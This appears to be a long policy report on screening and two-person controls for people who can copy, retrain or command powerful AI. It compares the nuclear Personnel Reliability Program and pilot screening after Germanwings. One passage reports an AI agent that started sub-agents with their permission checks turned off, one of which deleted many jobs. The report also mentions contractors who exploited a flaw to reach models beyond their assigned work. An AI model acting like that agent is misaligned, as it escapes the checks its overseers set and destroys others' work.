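# Vetting, two-person rules and personnel reliability for people who control powerful AI

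## Who controls powerful AI, and what screening tries to prevent

Vetting means checking a person's record, circumstances and conduct before or during a position of trust. Governments vet the people who handle nuclear weapons and state secrets, and banks and airlines run their own checks. Many of these institutions also use rules that do not depend on anyone's character. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an act or be present for it. Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone.

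The most capable AI systems raise the same problem of trust. A fairly small number of people can copy, retrain, redirect or switch off these systems, and as far as outsiders can tell, few of them are checked anything like as thoroughly as nuclear weapons staff. In this report, a "controller" is anyone who can copy, alter, redirect or command a highly capable AI system, a definition that covers people with very different jobs.

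### The controllers

The most direct way to control a model is to hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model on their own machines. RAND, the American research institute, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer has no control over a stolen copy, and that whoever has it can train away the safety measures. Engineers and administrators who can copy the weights are therefore controllers, however junior they are.

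Anthropic requires approval from two people for any access to the weights of its Claude models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document. In that document, Anthropic concedes that its protections do not extend to sophisticated insiders and says that no other leading developer's protections do either.

Other staff may never handle the weight files, but they can change what a model learns or which requests it will carry out, because they choose its training data, write its standing instructions and switch its filters on and off. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue employee could poison the data or corrupt the training code, and that the damage could compound unnoticed from one generation of models to the next.

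From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting at Anthropic left the outside contractors who give feedback on its models working without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting also turned off the log of what the filters would have caught, so there was nothing to check in the usual review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, ai.rud.is reports. The lapse seems to have been accidental, but someone could have used the same setting to remove the filters deliberately.

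The contractors used the models but did not control them, though users can gain more access than they were given. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), by April 2026 a few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They took no weights. A company that vets only its own employees misses other people who can gain access to its models.

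Executives and directors decide which models to train, who may use them and whether to release them to the public, though they seldom copy files or edit filters themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than its strongest model for outside customers, and said it had no current plans to release it. People inside the company therefore had a tool that people outside did not. Checks on such executives work only if somebody uses them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, may request an outside review of the company's risk report, but Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that it had not done so.

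Officials who can order a company to act, or pressure it until it complies, also control powerful AI. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute over how the department could use the company's models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute in London, treats the US government's handling of Anthropic as a public display of what the government can do to an AI developer. President Trump, who had been in a position to call the company a threat to national security, later said it was no longer one.

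Vetting varies widely among these people. An employer can make a background check a condition of an engineer's job. A chief executive answers to a board, which might not require the same check, and an elected official answers to voters.

### How trusted people fail

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. An American definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers anyone who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. Such broad definitions are useful for writing policy but less useful for designing a check, because the evidence that would expose a spy is nothing like the evidence that someone is having a breakdown.

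Most vetting is meant to stop insiders from betraying their organization to an outsider. Insiders may do this for money, out of conviction or grievance, or under threat. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder in an executive conference room. The company had found the device on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to Tucker's Associated Press report, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the charge as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications.

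OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, and prosecutors did not explain in the complaint what the recordings were for. A court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors pointed to "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. If the allegations are true, the engineer was after executives' conversations, which an employee with no access to weights could also have targeted.

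A controller can also fail without being disloyal. Illness, addiction, exhaustion or a mental breakdown can leave a person unable to judge what they are doing. Court and bank records usually reveal little about this incapacity, but doctors and colleagues are better placed to notice it.

An executive, an official or a well-placed engineer could also act for themselves, with no outside buyer, and use the system to take power in a company or a country. AI adds to this danger because it might replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed. Questions about foreign contacts and unpaid debts are a poor way to find a person with this aim, who may have neither.

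Value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about or will do, is the hardest failure to see because each step is too small to attract notice. Someone who would have flatly refused an order in their first year agrees to it in their fifth, having got used to the smaller changes in between. There may be no secret meeting or lie on a form for screeners to discover.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that even people whose values look sound may be unsafe, and calls this "human safety problems". Machine learning systems tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail badly on others. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make them fail. Dai sees no reason to assume that human values are different. People acquire their moral instincts in a limited range of circumstances. If they gain great power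 very quickly or face an unprecedented situation, their values may stop applying or give essentially random answers.

AI could shift a controller's values by accident. A system trying to help its user might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, or offer options that some part of the user could not resist. Other people could also use their own AI systems to shift a controller's values on purpose. Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job, because an attacker only has to check whether the target has changed their mind, while a defender must first work out how to tell manipulation from honest argument.

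Some AI safety researchers think the parallel is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when they don't understand a situation well enough. Dai grants that careful discussion among friends might eventually reach the right answer, but expects many wrong answers first, since instinct and argument can both be wrong in the same direction. Others accept that people behave badly in some situations and dispute only how urgent the problem is. All of this rests on an analogy, and Dai did not measure how often or how fast power or novelty changes people.

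The idea of a human safety problem is awkward for vetting, even if it is only an analogy. *Human safety problem*, a wiki entry on the idea, includes a description of humans as "safe" only in the sense that they have passed tests on "a very narrow distribution of inputs". A background check is this kind of test. It covers how someone behaved as a student, a tenant or a junior engineer, but hardly anyone has a record of how they behaved while controlling a system stronger than anything the public can use.

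### Choosing people and limiting them

An institution can try to choose good people, or it can limit what anyone can do. Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the insider's skills and any help the AI gives. Vetting is meant to screen out people with a motive to cause harm. Restricted access, logging and approval by several people reduce opportunity.

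A great advantage of limits is that they work without predicting how a person will behave. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights hinders a spy, a sick employee and someone who has typed the wrong command. Selecting people requires predicting their behavior, and a method that predicts one kind of failure may be useless for another. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, and single out foreign agents as difficult to catch.

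But people have to set the limits and can lift them, and the limits also have gaps. In another incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because of the deletion. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks, according to ai.rud.is, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

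Limits are weakest for the people who administer them and the people who can order exceptions, such as system administrators, chief executives and heads of government. Much still depends on who holds these jobs, so it matters how well anyone can pick suitable people for them.

### What a flag is worth

Any screening method, whether an interview, a questionnaire or a records search, can be treated as a test that flags some people and passes the rest. It can flag a dangerous person (a hit), pass a dangerous person (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). How likely a flagged person is to be dangerous depends both on how often the test produces each of these results and on the base rate, which is the share of the group that is dangerous.

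Suppose a company has 2,000 staff and 2 of them are dangerous. Its screening test catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the test flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 dangerous people and 0.05 × 1,998 = 99.9 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 1,898.1 | 1,998 |
| Total | 101.7 | 1,898.3 | 2,000 |

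The company has about 102 flagged employees, of whom about 1 in 57 is dangerous. If it dismissed them all, it would lose about 100 harmless people and fewer than two dangerous ones. There would still be a 19% chance that at least one dangerous person remained, assuming the test misses each of the two dangerous employees independently.

Catching more of the dangerous people hardly changes this. Even if the test caught all of them, only about 1 flag in 51 would be right. Most flags are wrong because the 5% false-positive rate applies to nearly everybody. To make half of all flags correct, the company would have to cut that rate to about 0.09%. A second test of the same quality, given only to people the first had flagged, would raise the share of correct flags to about 1 in 4, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Two tests that both react to debt or to foreign relatives will tend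 to flag the same harmless people.

Real screening is probably worse than the example. Betrayals are rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and nobody can say with much confidence that a test catches 90% of the people it is meant to catch. Paul Martin writes in RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (2025) that solid evidence about which behaviours give early warning is scarce, and he suspects that some official-looking lists of warning signs are little more than guesswork.

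Entry screening is even less accurate when employees become dangerous after they are hired. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders became harmful after they joined. Known cases may understate the number of infiltrators, who have good reason to stay hidden. If one of the two dangerous employees becomes dangerous only after being hired, a test at entry can at best find the other, and about 1 flag in 112 is correct.

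A flag is still useful, because it raises the chance that an employee is dangerous almost eighteenfold, from 1 in 1,000 before the test. An investigator with time for a hundred interviews should start with the hundred flagged employees. A company could also reduce false alarms by testing fewer people. If it tested only the 100 who can copy weights, it would have about five harmless people to clear, which is one argument for matching the depth of vetting to the level of access.

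What a company may do to flagged people depends on how much it would burden those who are innocent. Any step it takes against everyone flagged will affect about 56 harmless people for each dangerous one, so the harm it prevents per dangerous person ought to be more than 56 times the burden on each harmless one. A private conversation, a second approver or two weeks on full pay without access to the model weights would easily meet that standard, given what someone could do with a stolen model. Dismissal would need evidence about the particular employee beyond the flag itself.

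## Reliability: how nuclear weapons personnel are certified and removed

For decades, the US military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) has certified people for nuclear weapons duties and removed them when their health, conduct or judgment came into doubt. Removal doesn't require proof that they meant harm. The program is probably the closest model for checking the people who control powerful AI, and the military has counted whom it removed and why.

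### How certification works

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) sorts the jobs that require certification into two classes. A job is "critical" if its holder can help cause a launch, controls launch codes, or has both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it or its controls in a way that normal monitoring could miss. A job is "controlled" if its holder guards the weapons or has access to them without that knowledge. Missile crews hold critical jobs, and crane operators who move warheads hold controlled ones. Cooks and clerks without access need no certification. Each unit must keep its list of critical and controlled jobs as short as the mission allows and review it every year.

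A certifying official decides who may fill these jobs. This military or civilian official is responsible for the nuclear work and sees enough of the staff to keep judging them. The official reads the candidate's background investigation and personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Medical staff review the health records and refer anything doubtful to a designated medical authority, who advises the official. Candidates also take drug tests, and people in some command-and-control jobs face random polygraph examinations, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

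The official looks for dependability, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The decision is an "overall common sense judgment", with no score or pass mark. A few things automatically disqualify a person, such as drug dealing, a revoked security clearance or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. The official's own loss of confidence in the person is also disqualifying, which gives one commander a lot of discretion.

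The official can grant interim certification before a background investigation is finished. Two people with interim certification may not work together as a two-person team, so every team has at least one fully vetted member.

After certification, staff are under constant observation and must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. For example, someone in the PRP has to tell the unit commander about a pending divorce, according to Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program*. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

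If doubts arise about a person's reliability, the certifying official can suspend them from nuclear duties for up to three months at a time, and up to a year in total, without starting a case against them. Decertification is more serious and goes on the person's permanent record. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official examines every case. A decertified person can regain certification once the cause is gone, but only if the head of the service or agency approves.

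The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs a stricter scheme. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires staff to be recertified every year. A psychologist interviews them annually and gives them a written test at entry and every third year. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see a program doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties. Managers must resolve any doubt against the employee, though temporary removal alone is not grounds for stopping their pay.

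The Defense Department's manual requires no standard psychological test, and medical staff can clear a candidate from records alone if the records are adequate. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams urged the armed forces to examine every candidate and add psychological testing. The Energy Department now does both.

### What reliability means

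The Energy Department defines reliability as a person's "ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". The Defense Department's manual has a long glossary but doesn't define the term. Lloyd Dumas, writing for IPPNW (2023), an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear war, describes unreliability as a tendency to make mistakes or fail to carry out proper actions. One of his examples is an airliner that flew into a Colombian mountainside in 1995, killing 160 people, after its pilots entered the wrong sequence into the navigation computer. Loyal people of good character can be unreliable in this sense.

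Reliability in this sense means fitness to perform a known duty correctly. This definition assumes that someone has already worked out what the duty is and what counts as doing it correctly. That is mostly true for missile crews and warhead technicians, because they work from checklists.

A disloyal person can pass such a test. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, held PRP certification and led a ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 on. By 1981 the rules required "unswerving loyalty", but the program relied mainly on health records, personnel files and colleagues' observations, which might not reveal a spy who was careful to stay sober and do the job well.

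Reliability is also different from having good values. Someone with terrible values who follows every rule is reliable by the Energy Department's definition. An officer who develops moral doubts about killing millions of people may be a better person for it, but no longer has the required positive attitude. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a missile officer in training who had asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

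This limits what the program can do about value drift. Supervisors may well notice drinking, debts, anger or absence, but they have nothing to report when a person's aims change slowly and their work stays the same.

### How many people lose certification

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles the Pentagon's annual decertification figures from 1975 to 1990. In 1975, the services decertified 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the program, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978 and was 2.9% in 1990, when they decertified 1,900 of 66,510 people. The yearly figures add up to 66,133 decertifications.

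| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, convictions or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The categories do not include disloyalty. The services must still send the Pentagon a breakdown of removals every February, but public figures this detailed are hard to find for the years since 1990.

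People disagreed from the start about what the removals meant. Abrams argued in 1986 that they showed that screening was imperfect and that many unstable people were on duty at any given time. When the numbers were presented earlier, a Defense Department spokesman said the military was satisfied with its program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

The number of people removed doesn't show how many unfit people a program missed. If a program with 70,000 members correctly removes 2,000 in a year, it might have had 2,000 unfit members and found them all, or had 10,000 and found a fifth of them. The second program would be far more dangerous, but the number of removals would be the same. In practice, some removals are also mistakes, so the count overstates how many unfit people were found.

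The services removed 1,900 people over a whole year, so the 1990 figures don't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. If each had been unfit for three months before removal, about 475 of them would have been on duty at any moment, plus an unknown number of unfit people who were never identified. The 1,900 also included people with a poor attitude, who were not necessarily unstable.

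Removing someone does not necessarily mean that the initial screening was weak. A recruit who starts taking drugs in the second year had no drug use to disclose at the first interview. Abrams estimated that about 18% of certified people would lose their certification over a four-year tour. That share is high for an elite group, but it would be expected if many problems begin after entry and commanders act on them.

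A fall in the removal rate can mean that the workforce has improved or that the program has become laxer, and telling which requires evidence from outside the program. The removal rate for drug use fell after 1981, when the military introduced urine tests and a "zero tolerance" policy. In surveys of the whole military, the share of people aged 18 to 25 who reported using drugs in the past month also fell, from nearly 40% in 1980 to about 14% in 1985. So the services were probably removing fewer drug users because there were fewer of them. There is no equivalent of the urine test for bad attitude or poor judgment, so the removal figures for those are much harder to interpret.

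### Failures the program missed

The worst cases came from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine with PRP certification shot himself in a guard tower. Over the preceding weeks he had talked about suicide, pushed a threaded needle through the skin of his arms and said that he had died fighting in Vietnam in a past life. Abrams writes that the Marine would have been decertified if anyone had reported any of this.

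A year later, according to the Navy, a missile technician from one of the base's submarines killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, then himself. Investigators learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he had been a trained assassin, but his superiors had known none of this. During that year, another certified technician had murdered an elderly couple, and a Navy review found no problem with his screening.

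Evidence about the Marine and the person who killed crewmates existed, but the people who needed it did not have it. Abrams had warned in 1986 that inertia, camaraderie and peer pressure would get in the way of honest reports. Requiring people to report colleagues does little if they feel that reporting is a betrayal.

It does even less when the colleagues are all breaking the same rule. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a proficiency exam or known about the cheating. Commanders had certified these officers for their integrity. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) did not excuse the cheating, but it put part of the blame on the exam. The exam had begun as a check on whether officers could do the job and had come to decide their careers, so they sought the highest possible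 scores. The review found much the same pattern at a Navy nuclear school in Charleston. A program that looks for unusual individuals is poorly suited to noticing a whole group under the same pressure.

Other lapses involved fatigue and boredom. The Air Force twice punished officers over blast doors left open while one of the two launch officers in the capsule slept, according to Fox News' *Key findings in AP nuclear missile corps probe*. The AP also found a RAND study in which missile staff described burnout from exhausting and unrewarding work.

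At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, investigators uncovered a drug ring among airmen who guarded nuclear missiles. The Associated Press reported in 2018, based on Air Force records, that some had used or distributed LSD. Under the manual, such drug use automatically disqualifies a person. But by about that time the Air Force was moving its guards from the PRP to a separate standard, so the case only partly shows how well the program worked.

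Senior officers also lost their posts. In October 2013 the general in charge of the land-based missile force was removed over heavy drinking on an official trip to Moscow. The admiral second in command at US Strategic Command was removed during an investigation into counterfeit casino chips. The PRP depends on a superior who sees a person often, but officers at that rank have few superiors and probably see them rarely.

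### What the 2014 reviewers found

The independent review team visited Navy and Air Force nuclear units and listened to people of every rank. It called the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) "enormously wasteful, harmful" and said it failed to help commanders judge who was fit for duty. Inspectors combed through years of medical files, and one mistake could count against a whole unit, so commanders worked to guard the files against errors.

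Units suspended people for a sprained ankle or an eye appointment. Some units took away a person's identification card during a medical visit and returned it only after the clinic confirmed that nothing disqualifying had happened. At one group of sites, a medical official insisted on rereading each newcomer's whole record, which could keep a qualified person from work for six to eight weeks.

Paperwork was a fairly small part of the program's burden. According to Whiteman Air Force Base, the Air Force had more than 12,000 people in the program in 2012 and spent nearly 38,000 hours running it at its bases, or about three hours per person. Losing trained people for days or weeks over minor matters was a much greater burden.

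The rules also changed what people disclosed. Some of the most conscientious staff skipped examinations and treatment because they didn't want to let their teams down. Airline pilots face a similar temptation to hide health problems that could get them grounded. Other staff got out of unpleasant shifts by declaring themselves "stressed" and being suspended, which colleagues called "playing the card". Both practices made the program's information less reliable. Making suspension painless would reduce concealment but could encourage false claims of stress, unless the work itself became more bearable.

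A Defense Science Board task force had already complained of "bureaucratic excesses" in 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. In February 2014, the Air Force rewrote its PRP manual so that individual bases would no longer need extra requirements, according to the magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. Yet in June the independent reviewers could not find any commander who had ordered an end to the unnecessary practices. Commanders kept them as a defense against inspectors.

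GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), from the US government's audit office, describes later reforms, including new inspection procedures, central handling of some Air Force paperwork and the separate standard for Air Force guards. Under the current Defense Department manual, the services may not add their own PRP requirements. These changes address the complaints directly, but GAO mainly reviewed documents and interviewed officials, so its review cannot show whether staff now admit to problems sooner. Pentagon officials expected to need 15 years to carry out most of the 2014 recommendations and measure their effects.

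### The person who gives the order

The manual applies to the Defense Department and the organizations within it. It does not cover the president, who can order a nuclear strike without being certified by anyone. The two officers who turn the keys to carry out that order must let a commander review their medical and police records, and they can lose their jobs if that commander no longer trusts their judgment.

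There are reasons for the exemption. Voters choose the president, and an official who could suspend a president's authority over nuclear weapons could overrule an election. The PRP also requires a superior to judge each certified person, and the president has no superior. Even within the military, the requirements are looser near the top. A reviewing official whose only PRP duty is to appoint and certify a certifying official does not need to be certified.

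An AI company could borrow a good deal from this scheme, including its definition of a critical job. An engineer who could copy model weights or corrupt a training run without normal monitoring catching it is in much the same position as a technician who could secretly disable a warhead. The Energy Department's rule for adding jobs to its program is also worth copying. Managers must first consider whether tighter controls would make certification unnecessary, and use those controls if practicable.

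The company would need spare staff. If 100 employees could copy the weights and the removal rate matched the nuclear forces' 3%, about three would lose certification each year, and more would be on suspension. Without replacements, managers would be tempted to ignore warnings. According to Abrams, an Air Force major in 1969 knew that three men had dangerous psychiatric problems but kept them on nuclear guard duty because the unit was short of people.

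A company would find medical information harder to obtain than the military does. The military can review service members' health records without their permission, while civilian employees and contractors must authorise the review. A company would depend on consent, and employees who feared for their jobs might avoid doctors. The military manual allows a doctor to recommend suspending a victim of sexual assault without revealing the assault to the certifying official. A company could partly remedy the problem by applying that principle to all health problems, so that managers learned only whether a person was fit for the work.

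But a reliability program suits some controllers much better than others. It suits an administrator who guards the weights, because the duty is known and colleagues can see whether the administrator performs it. An executive who decides what a model should be trained to do, or whom it should serve, has no such checklist, and reliability is hardly the quality anyone would want from them. A company that copied the PRP unchanged would check its engineers closely but would not check its chief executive at all. Unlike the military, though, a company has a board that could legitimately judge the person at the top. The board could require the chief executive to go through the same certification and could suspend their access to the models, provided the chief executive does not control the board.

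## Fitness of mind: Germanwings Flight 9525 and pilot screening

Airline pilots must pass regular medical examinations, and between examinations they must stop flying if their health gets worse. This duty to self-report depends almost entirely on the pilot's honesty. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Several doctors had treated him that winter, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but nobody had told the airline.

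### What the doctors knew

*Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, sets out the co-pilot's medical history. He received his first medical certificate, without restrictions, in April 2008. That year Lufthansa's flight school accepted 384 of about 6,530 applicants, using tests of reasoning and personality, according to an aviation blogger's account, Fear of Landing's *Germanwings 9525*.

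In August 2008 the co-pilot became severely depressed and had thoughts of suicide. He interrupted his training that November, and took antidepressants and had psychotherapy the next year. Lufthansa's medical centre at first refused to renew his medical certificate. In July 2009, after a psychiatrist working for it judged that the depression was over, the centre issued a new certificate with a waiver that would become invalid if he relapsed. Its examiners renewed the certificate regularly, the last time in July 2014. They knew about the waiver and assessed his state of mind by observing him and talking to him, and nothing he told them caused concern.

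The co-pilot developed new symptoms in December 2014. He complained of poor sleep and failing eyesight, but several eye specialists found nothing physically wrong. From February he saw one doctor after another.

| Date in 2015 | What doctors did | What the airline learned |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | One signed him off work for 8 days; another referred him for treatment of an anxiety disorder | Nothing |
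| 22 February | Signed him off for 3 days | He was on sick leave |
| 24 February | Prescribed an antidepressant | Nothing |
| 9 March | Signed him off, end date unknown | Nothing |
| 10 March | Referred him to a psychiatric hospital for possible psychosis | Nothing |
| 12 March | Signed him off for 19 days | Nothing |
| 18 March | Signed him off for 5 days | He was on sick leave |

The 19-day note covered the day of the crash, but he never handed it in. Pilots and instructors who had flown with him in the preceding months told investigators that nothing in his behaviour had worried them.

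The co-pilot's exact illness remains uncertain because his relatives and private doctors used their right to refuse interviews. Most of the experts the BEA consulted thought the records fitted a depressive episode with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), but could not rule out a personality disorder.

The doctors had a legal reason to stay silent. In Germany, a doctor who unlawfully reveals a patient's secret can go to prison for up to a year. The law excuses someone who acts to avert an imminent danger, but doctors had no clear guidelines on when a patient's illness met that test.

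The co-pilot had financial reasons not to report his illness. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, the airline's insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799, and he had no other cover for lost income. In a December 2014 email, he wrote that the waiver, which was on his record because of his earlier depression, was making it hard to get such cover. Having it would have made it easier for him to report a second depression.

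### The locked door

The captain left the cockpit at about 10:30 a.m. local time. Within half a minute, the co-pilot had reset the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The descent took about ten minutes. Air traffic controllers called repeatedly but got no answer, and the cockpit recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened, and then violent blows.

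Aircraft makers had built such doors to keep hijackers out. Someone in the cabin could enter a code on a keypad to sound a buzzer, and the pilot inside then decided whether to open the door. If the pilot had collapsed, an emergency code would unlock it after 15 seconds, but a conscious pilot could block this by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. The BEA could not identify the sound of the switch on the recording, but concluded that the co-pilot had kept the door locked.

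On the outbound flight that morning, also while the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot had briefly set the target altitude to 100 feet several times. The aircraft was already descending as controllers had instructed, and its path did not change. This looks very much like a rehearsal. The flight recorder stored the settings, but French controllers' screens did not yet display them.

### Why the examinations missed him

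An examination can't detect an illness that starts after it. The co-pilot's last examination came about five months before his new symptoms began, so he might have passed even a perfect psychiatric test that day. If illnesses start at random and examinations are a year apart, a new illness will go unexamined for six months on average, and more frequent examinations would shorten that delay.

A better test helps with illnesses that examiners overlook, but it would do much less about concealment. By March 2015 the co-pilot's illness was visible enough for a doctor to recommend hospital treatment, but the people who could ground him relied on him to tell them. If he had seen an aviation examiner that month, he would have had strong reasons to hide what he had told his own doctors. Addressing concealment requires changing what happens to people who tell the truth, or giving examiners another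 source of information.

Aviation's method for setting acceptable medical risk was also a poor fit for a deliberate crash. A manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, starts from a target of one fatal accident due to a pilot's incapacity per billion flying hours. It then makes two allowances:

- Only about a tenth of a flight is critical, so pilots can become incapacitated ten times as often without missing the target.
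- The other pilot fails to take over at most once in 100 cases, which allows another factor of 100.

Some European countries use a "1% rule" to decide who may fly. The rule is based on a limit of one incapacitation per million hours. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so the acceptable risk of incapacitation for each pilot is about 1% a year.

Both allowances depend on illness occurring at random. Neither applies to a pilot who intends to crash, because he can wait until the other pilot has left the cockpit. Without the allowances, the same arithmetic gives an acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A psychiatric interview can't measure risk that precisely, and because the event is so rare, almost everyone it flagged would be harmless.

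### How many pilots hide illness

After the crash, Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues asked airline pilots from more than 50 countries about depression in an anonymous web survey (*Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*, 2016). Of the pilots surveyed, 12.6% had depression and 4.1% had suicidal thoughts, according to *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a systematic review of research on pilots.

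The studies in the review put depression among airline pilots at 1.9% to 12.6%. As a possible explanation for the range, the review suggests that pilots in the studies that were not anonymous may have feared for their careers. That is plausible, though the studies also differed in whom they asked and how. The survey by Wu and colleagues could have underestimated or overestimated depression, since severely depressed pilots may have been less likely to respond and pilots who cared about the subject more likely. Scarpa, Sventek and colleagues (2017), in *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor*, welcomed the survey but called the research on pilots' mental health insufficient.

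Reporting depression in an anonymous survey also doesn't prove that a pilot lied to an examiner. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) asked directly about disclosure, surveying 1,220 pilots recruited through a French pilots' union in 2022. Of these, 28.3% said they would not tell their medical examiner about a problem for fear of losing their certificate, while 54.0% said they would report one if their career were protected. Union members who chose to answer may not be typical, and people don't always do what they say they would.

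Some pilots avoid doctors altogether. When William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed American pilots, military aviators often admitted avoiding health care because they feared losing their flying status, and a broader sample of US pilots gave similar answers, according to *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a 2026 review. Doctors have no diagnosis to report for pilots they never see, so even a law requiring every doctor to report would miss these pilots, and it might well lead more pilots to avoid doctors.

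Older American evidence comes from pilots who already had a diagnosis. Between 1992 and 1997 an advice service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and recommended antidepressants, which at that time would have grounded them. The BEA reports what they said they would do:

- About 60% intended to refuse the drugs and keep flying.
- About 15% intended to take the drugs and keep flying without telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.
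- The other 25% intended to take sick leave, get treatment and return once cleared.

About 900 of the 1,200 callers planned to keep flying, most of them without treatment. The rule was meant to keep medicated pilots out of the cockpit, but it also deterred many depressed callers from taking medication. Callers to such a service were presumably more worried about their careers than most depressed pilots, so the percentages may not hold for the whole group.

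A 2003 study described by the BEA identified 61 pilots killed in US civil accidents between 1990 and 2001 whose bodies contained traces of a common type of antidepressant. Only seven had ever reported a disqualifying psychological condition to the FAA, and only three of those had reported taking such a drug. At later examinations, six of the seven said they had recovered and stopped treatment. The study shows that medical forms did not reliably identify which pilots were taking antidepressants, but it does not show that depression or the drugs caused the crashes.

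Examiners can contribute to the problem. In interviews with US airline pilots, *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues* found signs that some examiners steer pilots towards the "right" answers to keep them flying. The examiner may mean well, but the certificate is then very weak evidence of the pilot's fitness.

### The cockpit two-person rule

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015). It recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually come in. The recommendation was temporary and not binding.

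Pilots' unions disliked the measure. In February 2016 the European Cockpit Association complained that regulators and airlines had responded to an extremely rare event without properly assessing threats and risks (ECA, 2016). EASA was already running a public survey, which drew 3,784 participants (EASA, *Summary of survey results*, 2016). Individual pilots gave 86% of the answers, so the agency also analysed a smaller set of 268, with every answer from airlines, authorities and trade associations but only a sample of those from individuals. In this set, 165 respondents said the measure was not effective and appropriate, 81 said it was, and 22 had no opinion.

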